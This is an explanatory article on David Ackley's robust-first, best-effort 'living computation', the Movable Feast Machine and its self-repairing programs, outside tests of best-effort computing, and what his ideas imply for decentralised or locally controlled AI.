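# David Ackley on living computation and decentralized machine intelligence

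## Who David Ackley is and why he distrusts deterministic computers

David H. Ackley is a computer scientist who argues that computers should work more like living things, with many small parts that act locally, duplicate one another's work and repair damage, and no part in charge of the rest. He calls the software of such a machine living computation. Its programs repair, copy and move themselves, and compete and cooperate with other programs. Ackley started out in neural networks at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first doctoral student of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. According to the University of New Mexico's *'24 Nobel Prize in Physics cited graduate work by UNM professor emeritus* (2024), Hinton gave him the job of getting the Boltzmann machine to run. The machine is a network of simple on-off units that learns by adjusting the connections between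 them. The 1985 paper on it lists Ackley ahead of Hinton and Terry Sejnowski because the three put their names in alphabetical order. On his university web page, Ackley credits the other two with all the key ideas and himself with "lots of simulator hacking, data gathering, and text writing".

After his doctorate he went to Bell Communications Research, where his interest shifted to artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. With Michael Littman he bred simulated creatures that inherited ways of judging events as good or bad and learned from those judgments. In 1989 he also began a social network without central servers, in which each user ran their own world. He continued that project at the University of New Mexico, where he also worked on computer security modelled on biology from 1995 to 2006. Discouraged by the constant need for patches, he turned to the design of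 computers themselves. Since about 2009 he has been developing the Movable Feast Machine, a computer made of small identical units with no central control. He has been an emeritus professor since August 2018.

### Reliable hardware, efficient software

Almost every computer in use has the same basic plan. An active central processing unit takes instructions and data from a large, passive random access memory, works through them in order and writes the results back. In his lecture slides *Robustness in computer science*, Ackley (2011) described the division of labour behind this plan as a "Faustian bargain" in which hardware must be reliable and software must be efficient.

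Hardware determinism is the guarantee that a computer carries out every logical step exactly or else stops. One consequence is that a program run twice on the same inputs gives the same outputs, which is how Ackley explained the term in a short piece published by Wright (2016), *Great Innovative Idea*. He concedes there that determinism makes programming much simpler. But it also takes a lot of extra hardware, which programmers rarely notice. A digital machine uses a whole wire for each bit, and amplifiers throughout the machine push drifting signals back to a clean 0 or 1. Ackley (2013), in *Beyond efficiency*, compared this with the analog computers of the 1940s, which could work out how to aim a gun with fewer than ten amplifiers. Early digital machines used thousands to do similar work, though they were more flexible.

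So a digital computer has a lot of redundancy, nearly all of it in the hardware. A programmer who can assume the machine is flawless has no reason to add more in software.

*Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation* (Ackley, 2016) proposes an alternative to deterministic computing based on three overlapping ideas. The first, best-effort computing, applies to the whole system. Hardware and software do as well as they can, without guaranteeing a perfect result. The second, robust-first computing, means that programmers should make software survive faults and damage before they make it correct and efficient. The third, indefinite scalability, requires that a hardware design can grow to any size without re-engineering. Builders may run out of money, land, power or cooling, but the design itself must never limit the system's size.

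### Why determinism fails at large sizes

The argument against determinism needs very little machinery. Ackley grants that engineers can make a unit of hardware extremely reliable. They cannot make it perfect, so every unit keeps some small chance of an undetected error, a hardware fault that changes a result without stopping the machine or raising an alarm. Call that chance p per hour. One unit running for T hours makes about Tp undetected errors on average, and N units make N times as many:

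expected undetected errors ≈ N × T × p

If the builders know the largest N and T in advance, they can choose hardware with p small enough to keep N × T × p far below one. If they instead keep adding units of the same kind and keep the machine running, N × T will eventually exceed 1/p. From then on, the machine will on average have passed at least one wrong result to its software, which was written for a flawless machine and cannot detect the error.

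Ackley's paper puts no figure on p, so this example assumes a value of 10⁻¹², or one undetected error per unit in a trillion hours. At that rate, a thousand units make about 0.000009 errors in a year of 8,760 hours, or one in roughly 114,000 years, which is too rare to justify redesigning a computer. A billion units make about 9 errors a year, or one every six weeks. The expected number of errors reaches one a year at around 114 million units. If errors strike independently, the billion-unit machine has about one chance in 6,400 of getting through a year without any.

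The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the formula counts errors without measuring the damage they do. A flipped bit has no effect if no program reads that memory again, but one in an address can ruin a week's work. How much nine errors a year matter therefore depends on the software, which is one reason Ackley does not base his case on hardware alone.

Ackley does not treat a very high limit on a machine's size as equivalent to no limit, even if nobody would need a larger machine. He classes the current internet addressing scheme as merely finite, although it allows more than 10³⁸ addresses. "Any appeals to practical sufficiency are irrelevant," he writes. One reason is that exceptions for big numbers would make the rule less useful for comparing designs. He also claims, on evidence he calls anecdotal, that a built-in limit causes trouble well before anyone reaches it. For example, if every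 node in a network needs a globally unique name from a fixed supply, somebody has to hand out the names and look them up, and an attacker can forge them, even if the supply never runs out.

Computer systems have also often reached limits that once looked generous. Ackley and Cannon (2011) presented the idea in *Pursue Robust Indefinite Scalability* at a workshop on operating systems. Akoush, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2011) record in *13th Workshop on Hot Topics in Operating Systems (HotOS XIII)* that Ackley won a laptop there for "the most outrageous opinion". High Scalability's *Pursue robust indefinite scalability with the Movable Feast Machine* quotes the paper's example of a sorting program for a 32-bit machine, which can handle billions of numbers before it runs out of addresses and someone has to rewrite it.

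Taken strictly, the requirement rules out a central clock, because its signal cannot cross an arbitrarily large machine in a fixed time. It also rules out starting up or resetting the whole machine at once. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Ackley described traditional computers as "deterministic, synchronous, centralized, and bounded", and said that these assumptions interlock to resist change. He therefore proposes to drop all four together.

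The arithmetic shows that determinism cannot hold in a machine that grows without limit. But indefinite scalability is a design rule that Ackley chose, and an engineer planning a machine of fixed size can accept the arithmetic and still build deterministic computers.

### What efficiency costs

Ackley has another complaint, which applies to laptops as well as city-sized machines. Robustness requires redundancy, but making a program more efficient means removing redundancy, which tends to make the program less robust. He calls the prevailing style "CEO software", for "correctness and efficiency only". An efficient program saves an intermediate result and reuses it, which is sensible unless the result is wrong. Then the program spreads the mistake, and programs that share memory can pass it to one another.

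His demonstration in *Beyond efficiency* compares three sorting methods. Quick sort and merge sort are standard fast methods. Bubble sort, which computer scientists often deride, repeatedly goes through the list and swaps neighbours that are out of order. On a billion items, quick sort took Ackley's laptop under ten minutes, while bubble sort would take years. He gave each method a shuffled deck of 52 cards and a faulty component that compared two cards and returned a random answer 10% of the time. The score was the sum of every card's distance from its proper place. A perfect deck scored 0, and the worst cases, such as a deck in reverse order, scored 1,352. A deck left in random order would average about 900. He averaged the scores over 1,000 decks.

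Bubble sort won easily. Ackley published these averages as a bar chart, and the programmer Kyle Beechly later reran the test and gave exact figures in *tensort* (2024). Ackley also tried a "sticky" comparator, which, in addition to giving random answers, repeated its previous answer half the time.

| Method | Beechly's rerun, 10% random answers | Ackley, sticky comparator | Beechly's rerun, sticky comparator |
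|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sort | 202 | over 550 | – |
| Merge sort | 201 | over 650 | 747 |
| Bubble sort | 4 | nearly 90 | 97 |

The reason is how far each method moves a card after one comparison, and whether it checks again. Quick sort picks a card, puts lower cards on one side of it and higher cards on the other, and never again compares cards from opposite sides, so a card that lands on the wrong side stays there. Merge sort combines two sorted piles by repeatedly taking the lower of the two front cards. If one pile begins with the card that belongs in 40th place, the other begins with the 2nd, 3rd and 4th, and a bad comparison sends the 40th out first, it goes to the front of the combined pile. In the next merge, the low cards behind it can't come out until it does, so one wrong answer has misplaced several cards by a long way. In bubble sort, a wrong answer moves a card by one place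 or leaves a high card partway to its correct position, and the next pass usually fixes this. The errors that survive are mostly those made near the end of the sort, when there is no later pass to correct them.

Bubble sort also makes many more comparisons. An unoptimised version making 51 full passes would perform 2,601, whereas merge sort never needs more than 249 for 52 cards. Ackley's own follow-up suggests that the extra comparisons explain part of bubble sort's advantage. When he had quick sort and merge sort repeat each comparison six times and take the most common answer, they became competitive with bubble sort, even though six times 249 is only 1,494. He calls this "a cheap hack", and it failed with the sticky comparator, where both modified methods scored above 250, much worse than bubble sort's score of nearly 90. A sticky comparator tends to repeat its last answer, so asking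 it the same question several times in a row often just repeats the error. Bubble sort returns to a question only after making other comparisons, and in the meantime each answer affects a card's position by only one place.

Four years before Ackley's essay, Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári (2009), in *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, tested six standard sorts on lists of 10 to 200 numbers. They added random noise to the values before each comparison, so close values were the most likely to come out in the wrong order. Bubble sort was the most robust of the six, and more comparisons generally meant a more accurate result. Insertion sort was an exception. It was slow but also inaccurate, because one bad comparison can upset the position of every other item. Merge sort beat four of the other five on both accuracy and number of comparisons. Extra work protects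 a program only if it goes into rechecking and each mistake does little damage.

In *Comparison Criticality in Sorting Algorithms*, Jones and Ackley (2014) asked how much harm to expect from a fault in a given comparison in traditional sorting algorithms, rather than the usual question of how likely the whole output is to be correct. They call this expected harm the comparison's criticality. They found that even familiar algorithms have a structure of more and less critical comparisons, but the ranking could change when they switched from one reasonable measure of error to another. So a claim that one sorting algorithm is more robust than another is incomplete without a stated measure of error.

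Ackley chaired the committee for Thomas Jones's dissertation, *Criticality Assessments for Improving Algorithmic Robustness*. Jones (2018) found that efficient sorting algorithms are less robust at large scale than less efficient ones. On matrix multiplication, Jones cut the size of the output error by 38% to 63%, with almost the same number of failures, by moving the failures to places where they did less harm.

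Ackley's slides seem to overstate the conflict between efficiency and robustness by calling them "mortal enemies". Beechly wrote sorting methods that keep roughly the growth rate of the fast algorithms but check small groups of cards in several different ways. Two of them had error scores of 11 and 1 on the card test, against bubble sort's 4. On 2,048 items, bubble sort took 67 seconds and scored 707, while merge sort took under 3 thousandths of a second and scored 319,199. The better of Beechly's two methods took 47 thousandths of a second and scored 3,255. It was about 17 times slower than merge sort, but its error was about 98 times smaller, which looks like a slowdown a designer can choose to accept. With the sticky comparator, though, even a more elaborate version scored 292 on the card test, three times bubble sort's error. *Beyond efficiency* describes the relation more mildly than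 the slides do, as a trade-off to study and manage.

### Error correction, checkpoints and restarts

Most engineers would answer that large computers already deal with faults. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data to find and repair the most common bit flips. Checkpoints help with failures that stop a program. Open MPI's *Fault tolerance* describes how programs periodically write their vital state to disk so that operators can restart from the last copy. Ackley acknowledges that such techniques have served data centres well, but complains that they rarely reach the mass market.

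The theory behind the reply dates to 1952, when John von Neumann asked whether a reliable machine could be built from unreliable parts. Ackley goes through the result in his slides. Three copies of a signal are fed to a component that takes a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the voter itself fails with probability ε, the output is wrong with a probability of roughly ε + 3η², since two copies must be wrong at once to outvote the third. With η at 1% and ε at 0.1%, the error falls from 1% to about 0.13%. The scheme works as long as ε stays below about 8%, but some error always remains because the last voter in the chain can fail.

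Error correction weakens the scaling argument by greatly lowering p. In the illustration above, cutting p by a factor of a million takes the billion-unit machine from 9 errors a year back down to 0.000009. That may be enough for any machine whose size its builders know. At the 2011 workshop where Ackley won his prize, during a separate discussion of computer memory, Margo Seltzer of Harvard told a colleague worried about random bit flips that they are very unlikely in practice. But *Fault Tolerance of Sorting Algorithms Under Varying Input Characteristics* treats silent corruption from bit flips as a threat to all modern computer systems. A lower p also moves the crossover but doesn't remove it, so a machine another million times larger is back to 9 errors a year.

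Checkpoints are a limited answer to this argument because they rescue only computations that have visibly failed. An undetected error triggers no restart, and the next checkpoint saves the corrupted result. Restarting a whole machine from a common saved state also requires the kind of global reset that Ackley's rule forbids, though this is a problem only if one accepts the rule.

The reply answers the scaling argument only for machines of a planned size. It does much less to address the argument that efficiency makes programs more vulnerable to faults. In the card experiment, Ackley suggests sunspots and malware as possible causes of the faulty comparisons. Error-correcting memory guards against errors caused by sunspots. But if an attacker has rewritten the comparison routine, the memory will preserve the altered routine and deterministic hardware will run it exactly as written.

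## The Movable Feast Machine, Ackley's computer without central control

The Movable Feast Machine, Ackley's alternative to deterministic hardware, is a kind of cellular automaton, a grid of sites that each hold a little data and change it by a rule that depends only on nearby sites. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, a site is either on or off, and its next state depends on its own state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. All the sites in the Game of Life change at the same moment and the rule never fails, whereas sites in the Movable Feast Machine change at different times, in no fixed order, and a change may go wrong.

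The hardware consists of tiles, small identical computers that join edge to edge. Each tile is a conventional machine with a processor and memory, and runs the same control program from storage that survives a power cut. Each tile treats its working memory as one patch of the grid, so tiles that join together form a larger grid. *A Movable Architecture for Robust Spatial Computing* (Ackley, Cannon and Williams, 2013) predicts that all truly large computers will eventually be "robust spatial computers" of this general kind, even those whose tasks have nothing to do with space.

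### How an event works

The machine does all its work in small steps called events. The content of a site is an atom, and each type of atom has its own short program. An event goes like this:

1. A tile picks one of its sites at random. The event window is the small neighbourhood around that site, and the event can read and change nothing outside it.
2. Tiles keep copies of the sites along their shared borders. If the window includes any of these, the tile must lock them first, so that two tiles don't change the same site at once. Neighbouring tiles race for the locks.
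3. The tile checks the type of the atom at the centre of the window and runs that type's program.
4. The tile writes the changed window back to the grid, including any copies that its neighbours hold.

The Game of Life needs no program because its rules fit in a table with 512 rows, one for each arrangement of nine on-off sites. An event window in the Movable Feast Machine holds thousands of bits, and a table for even 1,000 bits would need about 10³⁰¹ rows. Programmers therefore write each atom's behaviour as step-by-step code in ulam, a language Ackley's group designed for the purpose. A compiler translates ulam into C++ and then into machine code.

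Within a single event, that code runs deterministically. This is consistent with Ackley's argument, which is about large machines running for a long time, because an event is short and affects only one window. The difficulty for the programmer comes between events, when other atoms may change the window. An atom's program can't assume that the window still looks as it did after the last event, and it can't store anything outside the window.

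The machine has no central clock or grid-wide addresses, and its tiles do not all start together. Programs have no fixed location either. High Scalability quotes the designers, who describe processing, memory and communication as functions of "movable bit patterns rather than fixed locations".

The machine has no clock, so Ackley measures time in average events per site, or AEPS. A grid of 10,000 sites that has run a million events has reached 100 AEPS. If each event is equally likely to happen at any site, about 37% of sites have had no event by 1 AEPS. By 1,000 AEPS, about two-thirds of sites are within roughly 3% of the average.

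### Three programs

The simplest complete program in Ackley's 2016 paper is Fork Bomb, named after a type of program that starts copies of itself until the computer grinds to a halt. Each time it runs, its one working line copies the atom at the centre of the window into a randomly chosen adjacent site, replacing whatever was there.

One Fork Bomb in an empty grid becomes two after its first event. Soon the copies in the middle of the patch only overwrite one another and growth continues only at the edge, so the patch widens at a roughly steady rate instead of doubling repeatedly. Local rules slow the damage but don't stop it, because the event loop lets Fork Bomb overwrite any atom it reaches. Other programs have to provide their own defences.

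Demon Horde Sort, one of the earliest programs for the machine, sorts numbers. They enter a channel on the right and leave on the left, ideally with small ones near the top and large ones near the bottom. Atoms called Sorters carry the numbers across, and each Sorter stores the last number it moved. If that was 500 and it next meets an 800, it moves the 800 to the left and tries to move it down. If it then meets a 300, it tries to move the 300 up.

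A Sorter can easily move a number the wrong way. One that has just moved a 200 will push a 300 down, even if most of the numbers in the channel are larger than 300. But each number meets many Sorters on its way across, and each one moves it only a short way. Bubble sort withstood bad comparisons in Ackley's card test for much the same reason. A much slower feedback mechanism keeps the number of Sorters reasonable, and the programmer can mostly ignore it when working on the sorting.

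The width of the channel limits how finely the program can separate the numbers, and the results generally improve as the channel gets longer relative to its width. Ackley's answer to how the program can possibly sort correctly is "It doesn't." He adds that the numbers arrive unpredictably, so at any moment it isn't clear what the correct maximum is. This uncertainty comes partly from the problem he chose, since a finished list does have one correct order. The 2016 paper gives no error score or running time for Demon Horde Sort, so it can't be compared with the methods in the card test.

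One of Ackley's demonstrations of self-repair is a small data switch, run on four simulated tiles, that sends each piece of data it receives to the correct one of four ports. The switch starts as a single atom, which builds a box, surrounds it with protective walls containing the ports, and fills it with evenly spaced routing atoms. Routing atoms near a port detect it and pass the information on to the others, until every part of the box has a gradient pointing towards each port. Each piece of data carries 32 bits and a sequence number, and follows a gradient to its port.

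By 1,000 AEPS the switch had completely assembled itself, though it still had a backlog of data, and by 2,000 it was running smoothly. At 2,500 AEPS the experimenters reset three of the four tiles. The part of the switch on the remaining tile began at once to regrow the rest, without an operator restoring it from a checkpoint, and by 3,000 AEPS the switch was "almost healed".

The damage in this test was easier to recover from than many real failures, because the three tiles worked properly after the reset and the damage erased atoms instead of leaving false ones that could disrupt the surviving ones. The paper shows snapshots of one run but gives no success rate over repeated trials or count of the data lost. It also doesn't establish how much damage the switch can take, though the switch couldn't have regrown if all four tiles had been reset.

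### Digital cells and physical tiles

A program on a shared grid must hold itself together and keep other programs out. *Digital protocells with dynamic size, position, and topology* (Ackley, 2018) presents a structure called C211 that does this with a membrane, like a living cell. Such a structure is hard to program because it is larger than an event window, so no single event can read or move all of it. The atoms inside C211 coordinate its movements by passing messages between neighbours. The two-layered membrane stores no information of its own and adapts to the activity inside it.

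Ackley wrote C211 in SPLAT, an extension of ulam in which a programmer describes a small pattern of atoms and the pattern that should replace it. SPLAT let him add cell splitting and fusion with very little code.

A year later, in *Building a survivable protocell for a corrosive digital environment*, Ackley (2019) tested a new version, C214, in surroundings he designed to be destructive, a harsher test than a clean reset. With better self-repair and active defences, its membrane had a median survival time more than ten times that of C211. But the cells are mainly containers for later work. Ackley described C211 as leaving plenty of unused state for future engineering or evolution, and C214 as offering a more stable environment for future layers of software.

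In 2023 Ackley presented another conference paper, *A robust programmable replicator for an indefinitely scalable machine*. *Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of work aimed at custom-built experimental hardware, but that description doesn't establish whether the replicator ran on physical tiles.

The group had prototype tile hardware by around 2009, but in 2016 Ackley still described the work as "mostly in simulation". Ulam programs then ran in the simulator, and he hoped to load them onto real tiles soon. By November 2019 he had started building a new generation of hardware, the T2 tiles, according to a physicist's blog post, *Dave Ackley's T2-Tile Project, First Thoughts* (2019). Creative Good's *Why we might transform computers into "tiles"*, apparently from 2021, describes working prototypes as flat boxes with connectors on all four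 sides and shows seven running together. Users can plug in or remove a tile while the others keep running.

The data switch ran in simulation, and physical tiles exist and work together in small numbers. The published record is much less clear about which programs the tiles have run and about the state of the project in 2025 and 2026.

A handful of tiles is enough to test whether a machine survives losing a part, but too few to test Ackley's argument about scale. At the error rate assumed earlier for illustration, seven units would produce one undetected error about every 16 million years. Prototype boards probably fail far more often, but mostly in ways that somebody would notice.

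### Tests on ordinary supercomputers

The best measurements of best-effort computing come from outside Ackley's group and from conventional hardware. Moreno and Ofria (2022), in *Best-Effort Communication Improves Performance and Scales Robustly on Conventional Hardware*, tested it on a computer cluster at Michigan State University. Programs on such clusters usually run as many copies side by side, called processes, which work in rounds. Each process finishes its share and then waits for all the others, so every round takes as long as the slowest process. In the best-effort version, each process carried on without waiting, using whatever messages had arrived, and dropped new outgoing messages when the queue for them was full.

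They tried this on two tasks. One was a simulation of evolving digital cells, with 3,600 cells per process. The other was a puzzle with 2,048 points per process, in which each point had to be one of three colours and differ from its four neighbours. They ran both with 1, 4, 16 and 64 processes, each on a separate computer, so the total problem grew with the number of processes.

With 64 processes, the best-effort evolution simulation kept 92% of its single-process speed and ran 2.1 times as fast as the version that waited. The colouring program kept about 63% and ran 7.8 times as fast as its waiting version. It also found better solutions in the time available.

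*Trust, but Verify*, the August 2026 successor to this work by Moreno, Ofria and others, reports the same speed-up for the evolution simulation but a larger one, 12.5 times, for the colouring program. The best-effort speed is almost identical in the two papers, so the difference comes from the waiting version, which kept roughly 8% of its single-process speed in 2022 and 5% in 2026. The speed-up therefore depends a lot on how much the conventional, waiting version slows down.

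Moreno and Ofria measured delays and lost messages in further tests with up to 256 processes. Typical values changed little between 64 and 256 processes, but the worst cases became more extreme, with some messages taking over 10 seconds. The worst of these all involved one apparently faulty computer. Typical values were the same in 256-process runs with and without that computer. If every process had to wait for the slowest one, that computer could have held up all the others.

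The tradeoff for this speed is that two runs of the same program no longer give identical results, which makes errors harder to trace and experiments harder to repeat. When two processes shared a computer and exchanged messages as fast as they could, about a third of the messages failed to arrive. The researchers also found an unprogrammed feedback loop in which a delayed process sent fewer messages, so its partner had less to read, ran faster, and sent more messages to the process that was already behind. They fixed this with larger queues and a faster way of reading messages in bulk.

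The 2026 work also includes a machine that looks more like Ackley's, the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine. This single giant chip for AI work has about 880,000 small processors in a grid, each with 48 kilobytes of memory and a direct connection only to its neighbours. Moreno and colleagues used it to simulate 226 million evolving agents for 5 million generations. They took samples as the simulation ran and reconstructed the family tree from markers in the agents' genomes, rather than trying to record every birth.

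In February 2026 a fault developed in the chip they were using. About 5% of the data words copied out of one small region had flipped bits, which corrupted 0.03% of all the genomes they collected. The fault was easy to handle because it stayed in one place and damaged only the records. Checks showed that the simulation itself was unaffected, and the work continued for the two months the chip remained in service. A subtler problem was that family lines tended to drift from the bottom of the chip to the top, because agents were slightly more likely to migrate in that direction. A small consistent bias like this builds up, while random errors tend to average out over a large population.

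These experiments give Ackley good evidence against making every processor wait for every other one, but much less evidence for giving up determinism in the hardware. The processors were conventional, the 2022 tests assumed that any message that arrived was intact, and nothing in either program rebuilt itself or spread to new machines. Moreno and Ofria explain that waiting becomes a bottleneck well before hardware errors become critical, which happens at thousands or millions of processors. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from avoiding delays, which would be worth doing even on perfect hardware.

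The researchers also disagree with Ackley about what to build on. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020), an earlier paper on the same evolution simulation, recommends using existing commercial machines on the way to unlimited ones. It proposes networks in which the time to send a message grows only with the logarithm of the machine's size. Ackley's rule excludes such networks, because in an arbitrarily large machine the distance between two parts, and so the time a signal needs, grows faster than that. In 2026 Moreno and colleagues also argued for looking beyond custom hardware because the most powerful machines available are overwhelmingly designed for AI.

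### What the machine has not been shown to do

The programs demonstrated in Ackley's 2016 paper and in his summaries of the two cell papers copy themselves, sort numbers, route data and maintain a membrane. None of them does any machine learning, and none is an everyday application such as a database. Ackley also doesn't show the machine beating a conventional computer on speed, cost or energy at any task.

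Learning may still suit best-effort computing. Moreno and colleagues list stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, as a good candidate because it reaches a result through many small, noisy corrections. Other researchers have run best-effort versions of it. But training a large network also involves combining corrections from all over the machine. In the Movable Feast Machine, that information would have to cross the grid one event window at a time, and Ackley's demonstrations don't measure how much this would slow training.

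## What Ackley says about AI, and what follows from his position

Ackley has published very little directly about AI. His 2016 paper on indefinite scalability, written for a conference of AI researchers, has one paragraph about it, on an old division in the field. "Neats" want to build AI on formal methods, such as logic, whose results they can prove. "Scruffies" expect intelligence to come from a mixture of methods and keep whatever works. Ackley argued that the dominance of deterministic hardware had given the neats a "home court advantage". He wrote that it was time for them to "try playing an away game", because determinism was starting to require too many resources.

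In 2024 Ackley told the University of New Mexico that many people who had worked in the field in the 1980s saw ChatGPT and the rest of modern AI as "the unbelievable grand success of the brain-like approach". In this approach, a network of simple components carries out a complex task, as in the Boltzmann machine.

That success fits poorly with his 2016 remark. Large neural networks are on the scruffy side, since developers train them and then test what they can do, with little theory to predict it. Yet they succeeded on deterministic hardware, the neats' home court, so that hardware can't have been much of an obstacle to this scruffy method. Ackley clearly accepts that neural networks work. He objects to how people build and control computer systems, and he has mostly raised those objections about software other than AI.

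His fullest comments on AI may be in Computing Up, the podcast he has hosted with Michael Littman since 2017. Computing Up's *Oren Etzioni All Over* (2023) describes a conversation with the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI about topics including language models, existential risk and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Computing Up's *Benjamin J. Kuipers* (2025) also describes episodes with Jonathan Frankle of the software company Databricks, on AI risks and the "beautiful messiness" of deep learning, and with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, on a hopeful view of AI. In "The Living Computation Theory of Everything", which PodcastAI's *Computing Up* dates to November 2023, Littman interviews Ackley about a video he had made. These descriptions list topics but not who argued what, so they are not evidence of Ackley's views.

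Ackley doesn't seem to have published an argument about extinction risk from AI, or a position on pausing AI development or regulating AI companies. He may have addressed these questions in the podcast's 60 or so hours of audio. The closest he comes in print is a passing line in a 2018 piece of fiction.

### Who should control a computer

Ackley developed his views on control much earlier, through ccr, the social network without central servers that he began in 1989. On his university page, he describes each ccr user as the "god" of their own world and a "mortal" when visiting anyone else's. He contrasts this with Facebook, where everything people share goes first to the company's servers.

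No authority sits above the worlds, so each one needs its own rules for how far to trust a visitor. In ccr, as *Real artificial life* (Ackley, 2000) explains, a world at first accepted messages of no more than 128 bytes from a new contact, enough to exchange version numbers and agree on an encryption key. If that went well, the limit rose to 1 kilobyte, and after a full greeting to 100 kilobytes. Even then, the world read only about 2 kilobytes a second from each contact and limited how much processing it would do for that contact. Ackley kept these limits for known contacts because a friend can still make a mistake or run faulty code.

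He tested the limits by having one world flood another with roughly 500 kilobytes of data a second. With the limits off, the target grew past 200 megabytes in about 15 minutes and nearly stopped working. With the limits on, it grew by less than 10 megabytes and ran at normal speed throughout. But flooding is a crude attack, and a size limit doesn't stop a short message that deceives its reader.

In the same paper, Ackley remarks that in any sufficiently large and distributed system, "nobody is in charge". He was explaining why computer security had become a "disaster", not praising such systems. The designers of early personal computers had no reason to build defences against viruses that barely existed, and the viruses soon followed. So he thinks removing central control isn't enough, and each part of the system also needs its own boundaries and defences.

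Ackley worked with Stephanie Forrest and others on another security defence taken from biology. They proposed making copies of a program differ from one another. If every copy keeps the same data at the same memory address, an attacker who finds the address on one machine can use it on all of them. A 1997 paper by Forrest, Anil Somayaji and Ackley was among the first to propose randomising programs for security, and operating systems now commonly randomise memory addresses. Ackley recalls that it was hard to persuade people to accept the idea because every version reduced efficiency somewhat. This work is probably the best practical support for his outlook, but it also shows that engineers can add diversity while keeping deterministic hardware.

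In 2016 he extended the idea of self-defence to people. The human body carries a microbiome, a population of microbes, many of which help protect it. By analogy, Ackley proposed a "microcomputome" of personal machines that travel with their owner, deal with outside computers on the owner's behalf and are "beholden to none but us". He argues that law and custom should treat these machines as part of the owner's body.

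### The paper from 2039

Ackley develops the microcomputome further in *The Path to Best Effort* (Ackley, 2018), a mock research paper dated 2039 that he labels speculative fiction. Its narrator looks back in disbelief at a time when a single chip handled a user's medical and financial information along with "all the catpix and the scum of the Internet".

In the story, attackers use software updates to take over partly automated cars in 2025 and drive them into crowds leaving a football championship. In 2026, malware in household electricity meters switches thousands of them on and off in unison, blacking out much of North America and setting off a world war. The narrator blames what he calls leverage. Engineers had removed so much redundancy that tiny causes could have enormous effects, and manufacturers then "pumped out a billion copies".

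The line about extinction comes just before the attack on the cars. The narrator recalls that people in the 2010s worried about a "super genius AI" wiping out humanity, but that by 2025 "we'd be lucky to get that far". The joke is that ordinary insecure software might cause a catastrophe first. It is weak evidence of what Ackley thinks about AI risk today, because the narrator is fictional and the line was written four years before ChatGPT.

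The survivors make manufacturers liable for faulty software and ban updates to new devices unless the user physically approves them. These rules apply to software in general, and Ackley doesn't present them as proposals for AI.

The story also suggests why a personal machine would stay loyal. Microbes that depend on a body generally do better by protecting it, because they die if it dies. Ackley calls this "shared fate" and builds it into a fictional toy, Baby Dooper, that learns from one child and has no backup, so it loses everything it has learned if its battery runs out. But the software he wants for his own machine copies itself and moves to new hardware. A program that can leave its owner's machine no longer shares the owner's fate, and Ackley doesn't explain how to reconcile the two ideas.

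### A case against monolithic AI

Ackley has not set out an argument against monolithic AI systems, each of which is one large model that one organisation trains, controls and runs as many identical copies. His premises do suggest one:

1. A deterministic machine that keeps growing will eventually pass undetected errors to its software. (Stated by Ackley.)
2. Efficient software has little redundancy, so a small fault or a successful attack can do a lot of damage. (Stated.)
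3. Programs are harder to attack when their copies differ. (Stated, about ordinary software.)
4. Putting many important things under one point of control makes failures larger. (Stated by the narrator of the 2039 paper, about password managers.)
5. A person's own machines should answer only to that person. (Stated.)
6. Monolithic AI systems have the same weaknesses as the software and hardware Ackley criticises. (Inferred.)
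7. Those weaknesses outweigh the benefits of building AI this way, at least where people depend on it for something important. (Inferred.)
8. People should therefore rely on many different AI systems under local control. (Inferred.)

The argument depends mostly on the seventh premise, and Ackley has not compared the benefits and drawbacks for AI. The fourth premise is more precise than it looks. The 2039 paper criticizes password managers because putting every password behind a single master password leaves the expected loss unchanged but makes the outcome more variable.

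The same arithmetic applies to copies of an AI system. Suppose a thousand systems each have a 1% chance of falling to some attack. If they are identical, an attack that works on one works on all, so there is a 1% chance of losing all of them and a 99% chance of losing none. If they differ enough for the attack to succeed or fail independently on each one, the average loss is still ten systems, but the chance of losing more than 30 is below one in a million. However, the chance of losing at least one rises from 1% to over 99.99%. Diversity therefore helps when damage adds up system by system, but makes things worse if a single compromised AI could cause a catastrophe.

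The argument also runs together central hardware, central training and central ownership, which can come apart.

The point about undetected errors applies only to hardware. Large data centres already consist of interchangeable servers that technicians swap out when they fail, as Creative Good notes, and one company can still run a single model on all of them. If that company replaced its servers with a million tiles and got the model to run on them, it would resolve Ackley's objection to the hardware but have as much control over the model as before.

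Ackley has said least about central training. His work on diversity seems relevant, but shuffling a program's memory addresses changes only where it keeps its data, not how it behaves. A prompt that tricks a language model exploits what the model has learned, so it would work just as well on a shuffled copy. Guarding against it would take models that had learned different things, which is a much more expensive kind of diversity. Hinton stresses that identical models can pool what they learn, and this defence would give up that advantage.

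Ackley's writing most strongly supports an objection to central ownership, the concern behind both ccr and the microcomputome. This objection doesn't depend on new hardware. Someone who runs a model on their own laptop, and can change it or switch it off, already has much of the control Ackley wants, even if a large company trained the model. New hardware wouldn't guarantee that control either. In the 2039 story, "the big AI companies" are among the buyers who have locked up most of the supply of the largest tiles, and Mark Hurst of Creative Good worries that large technology companies could take over the real design.

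In 2000 Ackley predicted that the people who physically own machines would end up controlling them, although manufacturers, service providers and governments would all like that control. AI has so far gone the other way, since most people use large models on servers that somebody else owns.

### Programming as farming

Ackley imagines large-scale programming as something like "agriculture or animal husbandry or ecosystem management" rather than central control. The programmer would set up the conditions and tend what grew. In his summary of the project, he says he uses reproduction, growth and healing as engineering tools, without trying to model any particular creature.

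Conventional computers could keep a place in this world, each as a "small and individually insignificant piece of a larger robust system", in the words of the 2039 paper. By the same reasoning, a language model might be acceptable as one replaceable part among many, though Ackley doesn't discuss that case.

His farming comparisons leave open how much control people would have. A farmer chooses what to plant and can destroy a diseased crop, whereas someone managing a forest has to work with many species that nobody designed. Self-repair makes this question more pressing, because a program that can regrow can also grow too much. The 2039 paper describes this flaw in Demon Horde Sort, Ackley's sorting program. Its input and output columns survived damage by growing until they reached the edge of the grid, and the narrator calls them "cancerous". The paper proposes rules under which programs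 grow only into empty sites, manage their own size and die cleanly when they are too damaged to repair safely, but it doesn't explain what would stop a program that broke those rules.

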